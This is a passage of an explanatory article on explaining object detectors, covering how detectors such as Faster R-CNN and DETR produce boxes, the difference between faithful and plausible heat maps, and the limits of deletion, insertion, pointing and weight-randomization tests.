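# Faithful explanations of object detectors, and whether interpretable architectures provide them

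## What does an object detector compute, and when is an explanation of it faithful?

An object detector is a program that finds objects in an image. It returns a list of detections, each made up of a box around the object, a class label such as "person" or "bicycle", and a confidence score. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) lists autonomous driving, medical imaging and video surveillance among the uses of object detection. Modern detectors are neural networks, often with tens of millions of learned weights, and a person cannot learn why a particular box appeared by reading those weights.

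An explanation of a detection is an account of what in the image and in the network produced the output. It often takes the form of a heat map, an image-sized map of how much each region mattered. Researchers can run a separate procedure on a finished detector to get an explanation, or they can design the detector so that some of the numbers it computes along the way already make sense to a person. Supporters of the second approach hold that its explanations are truer to the model. Much of the argument over that claim concerns image classifiers, which put a label on a whole picture, and detectors are more complicated to explain.

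An object detector might return two boxes labelled "person" for a photograph of two people standing side by side, and someone might want to know why it returned the left one.

### From pixels to boxes

The first part of a detector is its backbone, a stack of layers that turns the image into a feature map. This is a coarse grid with a long list of numbers, called features, at each position. In one version of the detector introduced in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), the backbone has 13 convolutional layers and neighbouring grid positions lie 16 pixels apart, so an image of 1000 by 600 pixels becomes a grid of about 60 by 40. The features at a position depend on far more than its own 16 pixels. The network proposes boxes from small windows of grid positions, and Ren and colleagues report that each window's receptive field, the area of the input that can influence the result,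 is 228 pixels wide. If the left person's head is 40 pixels wide, the features at the head also depend on the shoulders, the wall behind and quite possibly the other person.

Next come the candidate regions. In Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, one part of the network proposes regions and another classifies them. The first part places nine reference boxes, called anchors, at every grid position, in three sizes and three shapes, for a total of roughly 20,000 across the image. Two small parallel layers then process the same features. One computes an objectness score, an estimate of whether the anchor holds an object of any kind. The other computes four numbers that shift and resize the anchor to fit the object better. The best proposals go to the second stage, which pools the features inside each one, classifies it and adjusts the box again. One-stage detectors such as YOLO and SSD predict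 classes and boxes in a single network without a separate proposal stage, starting from anchors or from a grid of possible object centres.

The scores and the box adjustments do different jobs, which Ren and colleagues showed by switching off each in turn in the proposal stage. They kept a second-stage detector fixed and measured its mAP (mean average precision, the standard accuracy score for detectors) on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. The detector reached 55.1% with the 100 best-scored proposals, but only 44.6% when the scores were off and 100 proposals were picked at random. Removing the box adjustments lowered mAP from 56.8% to 52.1% with 300 proposals.

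Many anchors fit the same person almost equally well, so the raw output is full of near-copies. Detectors usually remove these with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with what is left. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Ren and colleagues set the limit at 0.7 for proposals, which left about 2,000 per image, and their detector needed only the top 300.

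A third design uses neither anchors nor this clean-up. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) presented DETR, which starts from a fixed set of 100 learned vectors called object queries. An encoder first exchanges information between all positions of the feature map. A decoder then updates each query in six layers, using information from the image and from the other queries, and a small network turns each finished query into a box and a class, or into "no object". Training pairs every real object with exactly one query, so a second box on the same person counts as an error. To avoid such duplicates, each query's prediction has to depend on the other queries, and there is some evidence that it does. When Carion and colleagues applied ordinary non-maximum suppression to the output of the first decoder layer, where predictions cannot yet be compared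 across queries, accuracy rose. When they applied it to the output of the last layers, accuracy fell slightly because the suppression removed correct boxes.

### One detection, several things to explain

A classifier gives one score per class, so "explain this output" usually means "explain this score". For a detector's output on the left person in the photograph, the same request could mean at least three things.

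It could be about the class score: why "person"? It could be about the box: why does it stop at the left elbow, or at the shoes? The answers may well differ, since a face could settle the class while contributing nothing to the position of the bottom edge. Each of the four edges is a separate target, and an awkward one, because many detectors never output an edge. Faster R-CNN predicts the centre and the size of a box relative to its anchor. If the anchor has its centre at *x*ₐ and the width *w*ₐ, and the network outputs *t*₁ and *t*₂, then

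centre = *x*ₐ + *w*ₐ · *t*₁  and  width = *w*ₐ · exp(*t*₂),

and the left edge is the centre minus half the width. Suppose that covering some patch of the image moves the centre 5 pixels to the right and widens the box by 10. The left edge has not moved at all, while the right edge has moved by 10 pixels. A heat map for the centre would mark that patch as important, and a reader who took it as a map for the left edge would be wrong.

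An explanation of one person's detection also has to distinguish that person from others in the image. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, a heat-map technique made for classifiers, to the class score of single detections from the one-stage detector YOLOv3. The maps highlighted all objects of similar categories, because Grad-CAM on YOLOv3 amounts to displaying one feature map that holds the values for many detections at once. For the photograph of two people, such a map would highlight both, so it would not explain the detection of the person on the left.

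Duplicate removal adds a complication that classifiers do not have. A good box can be dropped because another candidate scored slightly higher, so whether the detector returns a box depends partly on the other candidates. Petsiuk and colleagues' method can explain any box a user specifies, including one that the detector never returned. When they applied it to a backpack that the detector had missed, the map still highlighted the straps. They suggest that in such cases the failure probably came at a later step, such as non-maximum suppression.

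### Finding the same detection again

Many methods and tests change the image and compare the outputs. This is easy with a classifier, because the score for "dog" exists before and after the change. A detector returns a new list of detections each time. Boxes can shift, merge or disappear, and nothing in the new list identifies which detection, if any, corresponds to an old one. So the first step is to find the original detection, such as the left person, in the new list.

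Petsiuk and colleagues worked out a rule for this as part of D-RISE, their method of explaining detections by hiding random parts of the image. They compare the target detection with every candidate box from the altered image and compute

similarity = IoU of the boxes × cosine similarity of the class scores × objectness of the candidate.

The cosine similarity treats the two lists of class scores as vectors and measures how closely their directions match, with 1 meaning the same direction. The altered image's similarity to the target is that of its best-matching candidate.

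Suppose the left person's box in the photograph is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, with a class score of 1 for "person" and 0 for everything else. We then hide a patch over the right arm. The nearest candidate box now stops 20 pixels short on the right, so its IoU with the original is 80/100 = 0.8. Its class scores are 0.75 for "person" and 0.25 for another class, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.75/√(0.75² + 0.25²), or about 0.95. Its objectness is 0.9, so its overall similarity is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.684. The second person's box has a perfect class match and an objectness of 0.95, but it shares only a 10-pixel-wide strip with the target, so its IoU is 10/190 and its overall similarity is about 0.05. The rule takes the larger similarity, 0.684, so the hidden patch counts as moderately important for the left person.

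Petsiuk and colleagues chose a product so that the three factors work like a logical "and", so a candidate in the wrong place scores low even if the detector gives its class a high score. But the product combines the targets into one number, which doesn't show which of them changed. An IoU of 0.8 results from a right edge 20 pixels too far in, a left edge 20 pixels too far in, or a bottom edge 40 pixels too high. The cosine also ignores the overall size of the class scores. In a detector whose class scores need not add up to one, all of them could fall by half without changing the cosine, and only the objectness factor could reflect the drop. For detectors that attach no objectness to their detections, such as Faster R-CNN, the rule leaves that factor out. The same example would then come to 0.76, so similarities from different detectors are not on the same scale.

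Matching is harder in crowded scenes. If the two people stand so close that their boxes share two thirds of their width, the IoU between the boxes is 0.5. Erasing the left person completely would still leave a match score of 0.475, from the neighbour's box. The heat map would then understate the importance of the erased region because of the matching rule, not the detector.

### Faithful or merely convincing

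An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) took this distinction from earlier work and urged researchers not to conflate the two. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the explanation is faithful or whether the model was right. Both papers are about language systems, but nothing in their definitions is specific to text.

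Petsiuk and colleagues averaged their heat maps over many detections of sinks and found high importance above the box. The annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink, but a tap is nearly always there, and the detector had learned to use it. A user who expects the bright spot to be on the basin would think such a map is wrong, though it may show correctly what the model used. It is more dangerous to trust an unfaithful map because it looks plausible. A heat map that neatly fills the left person's outline looks right to everybody, and it would look just as right if the detector had relied on the pavement.

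Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They also reject human annotations as the answer key, since these show what a model should use rather than what it does use. Improved user performance does not prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show what the model used.

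What remains is indirect evidence, and it rests on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found three behind the tests in use:

- Two models that give the same outputs reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful.
- A model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs has reasoned similarly, so the explanations should be similar too.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

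None of these assumptions is safe. Two detectors could both find the left person, one from the head and the other from the legs. Independence fails in a picture where hiding either the head or the legs alone changes nothing, but hiding both makes the detection disappear. Jacovi and Goldberg say they do not necessarily endorse the independence assumption, but every test that removes the regions a heat map marks as important depends on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because tests built on different assumptions can give different results.

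An explanation probably shouldn't be required to be perfectly faithful. It is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and anyone who searches hard enough will always find an input on which it misleads. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, and the degree may vary by model, task and even input.

### Rudin's argument and the first reply

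*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes post-hoc from intrinsic explanations. Post-hoc methods are applied after training to a model built without regard to explanation. For intrinsic explanations, designers constrain the architecture so that the architecture itself provides the explanation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as synonyms for this built-in approach.

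Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for the intrinsic side in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. By "explanation" she mostly means a second model that imitates the first. If the second model matched the first everywhere, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the original. So a separate explanation has to differ from the model somewhere, and the user does not know where. If it disagrees with the model 10% of the time, she concludes that the user can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

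An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still be unfaithful. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data she knows, so a second model could reproduce many of the predictions from race and "explain" them by a feature the first model never used. She also objects that heat maps show where in the image the information came from but not what the network did with it. Her example is a classifier whose heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", on the same photograph of a dog, look essentially alike.

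Rudin's argument is sound for imitation models but weaker against heat maps, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, the statement "Hiding the right arm lowers the similarity to 0.684" is true, even though it leaves out nearly everything about the detector. The argument does establish that a post-hoc explanation isn't guaranteed to be faithful, so someone has to test it.

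Her alternative for images is a bird classifier with a prototype layer near its output. The layer compares patches of the photograph with prototypes, which are learned representations of typical parts, such as the head of a particular sparrow. The network then adds up the weighted similarities to get the class. Rudin writes that the similarities are "the actual computations of the model".

The prototype similarities are the last of the network's computations, and they compare features that an ordinary backbone has already produced. This is the first reply to Rudin. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) had already made a version of it, calling the term "white-box" misleading because often only part of the model is transparent. Madsen and colleagues put prototype networks among the models in which designers constrain one part and leave the rest a black box. A built-in explanation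 covers only the layers it comes from and, like a heat map, doesn't explain the layers below. By Rudin's own reasoning, a summary of a few dozen similarities cannot equal a network with millions of weights. Rudin partly allows for this, since she describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that claims of inherent interpretability should face the same tests as post-hoc methods.

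### Three questions for a built-in explanation

The reply suggests what to check when a detector comes with its own explanation:

1. Does the displayed quantity lie on the path to the output, so that changing it would change the detection?
2. Does the output depend on anything besides that quantity?
3. Does the picture shown to the user correctly say what the quantity responded to?

DETR is a useful test case, although Carion and colleagues did not design it to be interpretable. For each query, the decoder computes an attention weight for every position of the feature map and uses these weights to take a weighted average of the image features. Carion and colleagues displayed the weights as coloured maps over the photographs, and the largest weights were mostly at the extremities of objects, such as heads and legs. The map for the left person is a natural candidate for explaining that detection.

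The weights do lie on the path, because the decoder uses them to build the vector from which the box and the class come.

Besides the attention weights, the output depends on the features being mixed, the other queries, the feed-forward layers in between, and the learned query. Carion and colleagues found that each query specialises in certain areas of the image and certain box sizes, so the left person's box depends partly on what the query learned in training. In their accuracy tests on the COCO photographs, predictions from the last decoder layer scored 8.2 points of mAP above those from the first, and removing the feed-forward layers lowered the score by 2.3 points. These averages over thousands of images show that the attention weights do not act alone, but they do not measure how much a given box depends on its weights.

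The picture is the least reliable part of the explanation. A bright spot on the head means that the decoder drew on the features stored at that grid position. But the encoder has already let every position exchange information with all the others, so those features may describe the torso, the pavement or the second person. This exchange also matters to the result, since removing the encoder layers lowered mAP by 3.9 points overall and by 6.0 on large objects. Madsen and colleagues describe the same problem in language models, where people read attention weights as the importance of words even though earlier layers may have moved information from one word's position to another's. Ji and colleagues note that many self-interpretable image models assign credit to feature maps and then use approximations to trace it back to pixels, which can introduce further error into the picture.

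Carion and colleagues only hypothesize that the decoder needs the extremities to find the class and the edges of the box. One could test this on the left person by covering the feet and seeing whether the bottom edge of the box moves.

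## What do deletion, insertion and pointing scores measure?

Covering the left person's feet and watching the bottom edge of the box would test one region of one photograph. Deletion and insertion scores test a whole heat map. The tester covers regions (deletion) or uncovers them (insertion) in the map's order of importance, and records how fast the model's output changes. Pointing scores compare the map with a human annotator's outline of the object, so they need no altered images. Papers on detectors often report all three together, but only deletion and insertion have much claim to measure faithfulness, and there are problems with that claim too.

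### Deletion and insertion step by step

Both scores began as tests for classifiers. The deletion test works like this:

1. Rank the regions of the image, which can be single pixels or larger patches, from most to least important according to the heat map.
2. Run the model on the intact image and record the output.
3. Replace the top-ranked regions with a fill such as black, run the model again and record the new output.
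4. Repeat with the next regions until nothing of the image remains.
5. Plot the output against the share of the image removed, and take the area under the curve.

If the map has found what the model relied on, the output collapses early and the area is small. The insertion test starts from an empty or heavily blurred image and adds regions back, the most important first. The output should then rise early, so a large area is good. With *n* equal steps and outputs *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, the area in either test is

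area = (½*s*₀ + *s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ₋₁ + ½*s*ₙ) / *n*.

We can again use the photograph of two people, divided into five regions that we assume are equal in area: the left person's head, torso and legs, the pavement, and the second person. Map A ranks them in that order. Map B ranks the pavement first, then the legs, torso, head and second person. The output is the detector's confidence in the left person. The numbers are invented.

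| Regions removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, map A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output, map B | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The deletion area is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2)/5 = 0.26 for map A and (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4)/5 = 0.52 for map B, so map A scores better, because a lower deletion area is better. For insertion, suppose the outputs are 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 with map A's order, and 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.0 with map B's. The areas are 0.72 and 0.46, so map A again scores better, because a higher insertion area is better. Many papers also report an overall score, insertion minus deletion, which is 0.46 for map A and −0.06 for map B.

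The calculation used only the order of the values on the maps, not their sizes. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) make this point about classifiers in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, and it applies directly to detectors. Map A would score 0.26 whether it showed a bright head on a dark background or five nearly equal shades of orange with the head slightly brighter, though a reader would get quite different ideas of what mattered from the two versions.

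Deletion and insertion also measure different things. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) presents VX-CODE, which builds heat maps for detectors by choosing patches to optimise these scores directly. For one surfboard, it picked the board and some of the surrounding sea as the patches that best restored the detection, but only the board as the patches whose removal did the most damage. Presumably the sea helps when only small parts of the board are visible, and matters little when the whole board is. So there are at least two defensible answers here to what the detector used, and no single map can score best on both tests. VX-CODE uses a separate map for each test, which gives it an advantage over methods that must use the same map for both.

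### Which output should the curve follow?

For a detector, the curve can track the class score, the box or both. Petsiuk and colleagues plotted the similarity from their matching rule, which combines the two. *DExT* (2022), a toolkit for explaining detectors, notes that earlier work tracked class probability and IoU together. It instead tracks seven effects as the test removes or adds pixels.

Separate curves for class confidence and IoU are useful because the two can disagree. Suppose that covering the head cuts the "person" score from 1.0 to 0.3 without moving the box, while covering the shoes only cuts the score to 0.95 but raises the bottom edge, so that the IoU with the original box falls to 0.8. A map that ranks the head first gets a steep class curve and, at first, a flat IoU curve. A map that ranks the shoes first gets the reverse. Neither map is wrong, because the first explains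 the label and the second explains the position of the bottom edge. Multiplying confidence by IoU gives 0.3 after the first step for the head map and 0.76 for the shoe map. The head map therefore gets the better deletion score, and a reader who sees only the combined score can't tell that it doesn't explain the bottom edge.

The two curves are still not independent. Once the class score is too low for the detector to return a box for the person, there is no overlap to measure, so the tester has to enter an IoU of zero. A map that explains only the label can therefore get a fairly good IoU score by making the detection disappear early.

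### When the second person keeps the score up

Tracking only the class score causes a worse problem, which classifiers with one label per picture don't have. Suppose the detector gives the second person a score of 0.95, and the test records the highest "person" score anywhere in the image. Under map A, the left person gradually disappears over three steps, but the recorded score stays at 0.95 until the last step removes the second person. The area is (0.5 + 4 × 0.95)/5 = 0.86. Map B also leaves the second person until last, so it gets 0.86 too, and the test cannot distinguish the good map from the bad one.

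The problem is worse for a map C that ranks the second person first, followed by the left person's head, torso and legs, and then the pavement. The recorded outputs are 1.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0, with an area of 0.46. The class-only score therefore rates map C as the best explanation of the left person's detection, even though it marks the other person as most important.

Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024), in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, proposed a repair called D-Deletion. After each removal step, the test considers only candidate boxes that have the right class and an IoU with the original box above a threshold γ, and records the highest score among them:

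output = max over candidates of [score × (1 if the class matches, else 0) × (1 if IoU > γ, else 0)].

The area under the curve is then calculated as before. If the left person's box doesn't move as regions are deleted, the example gives 0.26 for map A, 0.52 for map B and 0.46 for map C, so map A correctly ranks first with the lowest area.

In one example, two people were in view in a workspace shared with a robot arm. The class-only deletion curve stayed high even when the test had covered most of the target person. The D-Deletion curve for the same person had a smaller area under it because the other person no longer counted.

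Andres and colleagues then measured the effect on images of a battery assembly table seen from above, with several identical batteries in one image. The detector was YOLOv8, a recent one-stage model. They compared D-RISE with its predecessor RISE and with LIME, which fits a simple model to the detector's outputs on images with some patches hidden. RISE and LIME were made for classifiers and produce one map for a whole class, while D-RISE produces one for each detection. Lower scores are better.

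| Method | Deletion, single batteries | D-Deletion, single batteries | Deletion, mean of five object types | D-Deletion, mean of five object types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.755 | 0.281 | 0.200 | 0.084 |
| RISE | 0.766 | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.147 |
| D-RISE | 0.621 | 0.031 | 0.245 | 0.034 |

For single batteries, all three methods score poorly on plain deletion, but D-Deletion shows that D-RISE found the right battery and the others often did not. The method with the best average also changes, from LIME under plain deletion to D-RISE under D-Deletion. The exact figures are not very reliable because they come from only seven photographs, but the scores differ in the direction expected from their definitions.

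Andres and colleagues treat a related measure, the minimum subset, in the same way. It is the smallest share of top-ranked pixels whose removal changes the prediction. For D-RISE on single batteries, it was 35.8% of the pixels when only a change of class counted, and 2.8% when a displaced box counted too.

D-Deletion can never exceed plain deletion, because it takes the maximum over fewer boxes, so a lower D-Deletion score doesn't by itself mean that an explanation is good. The threshold is also a hard cutoff, so a box just below γ is ignored even though one just above it counts in full. In a crowd, a neighbour whose box overlaps the target's by more than γ would still keep the score high.

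Andres and colleagues got a stranger result on their other dataset, which has at most one gripper (the robot's hand) per image. LIME's deletion score for the gripper was 0.469, but its D-Deletion score was 0.032. A second gripper can't explain the difference. Either the detector began detecting grippers in the wrong places once the real one was gone, or it kept detecting the real one with a badly displaced box. The scores don't distinguish between these failures.

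### Masked images and the choice of fill

Few of the photographs a detector learns from have black squares over a third of the scene, so its output on such an image may depend as much on how unusual the image is as on the loss of evidence. A black patch adds hard edges and corners, and covering the pavement might disrupt the detection of the left person even if the pavement was never evidence for it. Such disruption can lower the deletion score even when no evidence has been removed. *Poly-CAM* (2022), which concerns heat maps for classifiers, warns that insertion and deletion are likely to produce outliers, and uses a blurred copy of the image as fill to reduce the problem.

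Published results on detectors are consistent with this suspicion but don't prove it. Petsiuk and colleagues compared D-RISE on YOLOv3 with simple gradient maps, which show how sensitive the class score is to each pixel. They judged that gradient maps could not explain a particular detection, yet the two methods had almost the same deletion scores, 0.044 for D-RISE and 0.046 for the gradients. Their insertion scores differed clearly, at 0.562 and 0.456. Yamauchi and colleagues found the same pattern with DETR on COCO photographs. D-RISE and ODAM, a method that multiplies feature maps by their gradients, had deletion scores of 0.149 and 0.150, but insertion scores of 0.839 and 0.659. It seems easier to destroy a detection than to restore one, so a low deletion score is weaker evidence than a high insertion score. Neither comparison includes the natural control of removing patches in random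 order to see how low the score goes.

The scores can also depend on the fill. If the left person wears black trousers, painting them black changes very little, so a map that rightly ranks the legs first will score badly. With a grey fill, the same map might score well. The choice of fill could therefore change which of two methods scores better. Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from an empty image, while *Iterative and Adaptive Sampling with Spatial Attention for Black-Box Model Explanations* (2019) uses constant grey for deletion and a blurred image for insertion. A blurred person may still be recognisable, in which case some of the "removed" evidence remains. Scores from papers that used different fills are not directly comparable.

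In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) removed pixels from classifiers' inputs in steps of 10% of the image, replacing them with black by default. They report that the trends stayed the same with Gaussian blur, uniform noise and other fills. This is the most direct evidence that the ranking of methods doesn't depend on the fill, though it concerns classifiers and new scores that they designed. On detectors, Yamauchi and colleagues found nearly identical curves with black and blur, but they compared the fills only for VX-CODE. That method chooses its patches by running the detector on filled images, so its choices may have adapted to whichever fill was in use. The comparison also doesn't show whether several methods would keep their order.

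The ranking of methods is not very stable. On Faster R-CNN trained for COCO, Yamauchi and colleagues gave D-RISE an overall score of 0.715 and SSGrad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM for detectors, 0.667. On Faster R-CNN trained for PASCAL VOC, scored the same way, D-RISE got 0.577 and SSGrad-CAM 0.719. The reversal may reflect a real difference in how faithful the methods are to the two networks. Either way, a claim that one method is more faithful than another means little unless it names the detector and the dataset.

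*Believe The HiPe* (2021), a paper on a masking method for classifiers, argues that insertion and deletion are free of human assumptions, unlike the pointing game. They need no human annotations, which is an advantage, but a person still chooses what replaces the hidden pixels and which model output to track. Yamauchi and colleagues defend the metrics because they have long been used, allow fair comparisons, and give good scores to convincing explanations. Long use makes results comparable, but it doesn't make them valid, and a convincing explanation is plausible but may not be faithful.

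*Poly-CAM* responds differently to the weaknesses of deletion and insertion scores, calling visual assessment the gold standard for comparing methods. This seems to be a step backwards. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judges applies here, because a person looking at the map does not know what the network used. Deletion and insertion scores are flawed but do measure the model's behaviour, and researchers can improve them with a better fill, a random control or a location term like the one in D-Deletion.

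### The pointing game, its energy version and compactness

In the pointing game, a heat map scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside the annotated object. The final score is the fraction of maps that score a hit. Some papers use the annotated box and others use the object's exact outline, which is harder to hit.

A single point says nothing about the rest of the map, so the energy version adds up all the values:

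energy score = sum of the map inside the annotation / sum of the whole map.

Suppose map A has the values 1.0 for the head, 0.6 for the torso, 0.3 for the legs, 0.1 for the pavement and 0 for the second person. Its total is 2.0, of which 1.9 lies on the left person, so the energy score is 0.95. A flat map, which explains nothing, would get 0.6 because the left person fills three of the five regions, so the energy score depends heavily on the size of the object. In the tests by Andres and colleagues, D-RISE hit the small gripper every time, a pointing score of 100%, but only 1.1% of the map's energy fell inside the gripper's box.

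Compactness is the preference for maps that highlight a small area. One way to measure it is the sparsity ratio introduced by Gomez and colleagues. This is the map's maximum divided by its mean, usually after rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1. Map A has a mean of 0.4, so its sparsity is 2.5. A map with a single bright region and zeros elsewhere would reach 5, the highest possible with five regions, even if the bright region were the second person. Compactness makes a map easier to read but has no bearing on whether the map is right.

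Pointing scores don't test whether a map is faithful to the detector either, because they compare the map only with the annotation. Petsiuk and colleagues note that these scores assume the model uses only the object and none of its context. When a detector does use context, a faithful map has to show it and scores lower as a result.

Yamauchi and colleagues trained a detector on images, 70% of which had a small square marker just outside the upper right corner of the object's box. The detector learned to rely on both the object and the marker. For one aeroplane, the D-RISE map highlighted only the marker, while the map from SSGrad-CAM++, another relative of Grad-CAM, covered almost the entire box. In the pointing game, the D-RISE map would miss and the SSGrad-CAM++ map would very likely hit, even though the D-RISE map showed a real cause of the detection that the SSGrad-CAM++ map left out.

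Petsiuk and colleagues ran a similar experiment with YOLOv3. They put a coloured dot at a corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in the training images. On normal test images, the detector's mAP then fell by 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs, relative to its usual level, so it had evidently learned to rely on the dots. A dot placed on empty background could make the detector report a hydrant, and the D-RISE map for that false detection correctly highlighted the dot. The pointing game cannot score this map because there is no hydrant to point at, even though false detections are among the outputs that people most want explained.

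Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that both pointing games evaluate only how well a heat map localises the object, but they still mention VX-CODE's high pointing scores when they defend its evaluation. Those scores, on 1,000 detections from DETR, show how the pointing games penalise context. VX-CODE's insertion maps, the kind that included the sea around the surfboard, had an energy score of 0.520 against the annotated boxes, while its deletion maps, which stay closer to the object, had 0.644. D-RISE had only 0.130. But when an object covers a fifth of the image or less, VX-CODE considers only patches within the detected box and a margin around it of one seventh of the image on each side. The rest of the map stays at zero, which must raise the energy score regardless of what the detector used.

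### ODExAI's standard set

Because there are so many scores, authors can pick the ones that suit their method. *ODExAI* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao, 2025) proposes a fixed set for detectors in three groups: localisation (the pointing game and its energy version), faithfulness (deletion, insertion and the overall score) and complexity (sparsity and computing time).

They tried the set on three methods. One was D-RISE. D-CLOSE also hides parts of the image, but combines segments of several sizes. G-CAME works from feature maps and gradients inside the network, then fades the result with a bell-shaped mask. The tests covered YOLOX, a one-stage detector, and Faster R-CNN, each on COCO and PASCAL VOC. These are the results for YOLOX on COCO:

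| Measure | D-CLOSE | G-CAME | D-RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.908 | 0.703 | 0.812 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.027 | 0.059 | 0.043 |
| Overall (higher is better) | 0.881 | 0.644 | 0.769 |
| Pointing game | 87.9% | 94.3% | 86.6% |
| Energy version | 35.5% | 67.2% | 18.5% |
| Sparsity | 25.0 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Seconds per explanation | 70 | 0.4 | 99 |

In all four combinations of detector and dataset, G-CAME came first in both pointing scores and last in the overall faithfulness score, while D-CLOSE had the best overall faithfulness score. On Faster R-CNN with PASCAL VOC, for example, G-CAME hit the object 95% of the time, but its overall faithfulness score was 0.250, against 0.655 for D-CLOSE. Choosing a method by its pointing score would have meant choosing the one with the weakest evidence of faithfulness every time. G-CAME's success in pointing is probably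 due in part to its mask, which suppresses the background whether or not the detector used it.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute D-CLOSE's faithfulness to its design, which hides regions and measures what changes. They may be right, but deletion and insertion also work this way, and that similarity could account for part of D-CLOSE's lead over G-CAME. The framework also describes deletion as tracking the probability of the predicted class and doesn't mention location, which would leave the score open to the problem of the second person.

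All six D-RISE scores that Nguyen and colleagues report for Faster R-CNN (insertion, deletion and overall, on COCO and PASCAL VOC) match those in Yamauchi and colleagues' paper to the third decimal. Yet Nguyen and colleagues report using 2,000 random masks, and Yamauchi and colleagues 5,000. Independent runs would be very unlikely to agree this closely, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

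Nguyen and colleagues call their comparison a toy experiment and list its gaps, including the small number of methods and the lack of a common scale for the measures. For the scale, they suggest using a "skill score" from climate science, which measures how much better an explanation scores than a deliberately bad one on the same measure. This would supply the control that the deletion results lack, since a low area such as 0.15 is not a good result if a meaningless map gets 0.16 on the same detector.

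## Do explanations change when the model changes?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes replacing a model with one that has learned nothing useful and checking whether the heat map changes. If the map for the left person looks the same after all the detector's weights are replaced with random numbers, it was not showing what the detector had learned. The paper also reports that, for an image classifier, some popular methods produced maps very similar to the output of an edge filter. Such a filter marks where brightness changes sharply in a photograph and has no access to any model, so its output cannot explain one.

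### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test has two versions. In one, the tester randomises the layers in turn, starting nearest the output and working down to the bottom, and compares the map with the original at each stage. In the other, the tester randomises only one layer. The label test trains a second network on the same images with their labels shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks to over 95% accuracy on the training images, but their accuracy on new images was no better than guessing, so they must have memorised the training data.

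On classifiers, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially under both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, producing almost the same maps however many layers had random weights. This method computes a gradient map but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, a common network unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

The results for Integrated Gradients were mixed. This method averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's average by how far the pixel differs from blank. A simplified version, gradient times pixel value, shows why the results were mixed. For a model that computes a weighted sum of four pixels with the values 0, 1, 1 and 0, trained weights of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.5 give the map 0, 0.9, 0.4, 0. Random weights of −0.6, −0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 give 0, −0.8, 0.5, 0. One sign has flipped,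 but the maps look nearly the same if only the sizes are shown, because black pixels score zero whatever the weights. In real networks, Adebayo and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high when they ignored signs, but dropped to zero almost at once when they kept them.

So the result can depend on how the tester measures similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier with a built-in map. After full randomisation, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, which suggests that the map had hardly changed. But the top tenth of the regions overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose values are all positive and close together. For example, the maps (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) rank the regions in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.99.

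If a method clearly fails these tests, its maps do not depend on what the network learned, at least for that network and those images, so they cannot help anyone find the network's faults. Passing shows much less, because a procedure that used the weights only to generate random noise would easily pass by producing new noise for new weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore calls the tests necessary but not sufficient.

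For detectors, Petsiuk and colleagues ran the weight-randomization test on D-RISE and report that the maps became unintelligible, though they give no numbers. This is reassuring but not surprising, because D-RISE uses only the detector's outputs, and random weights make those meaningless.

### Three detectors under the weight test

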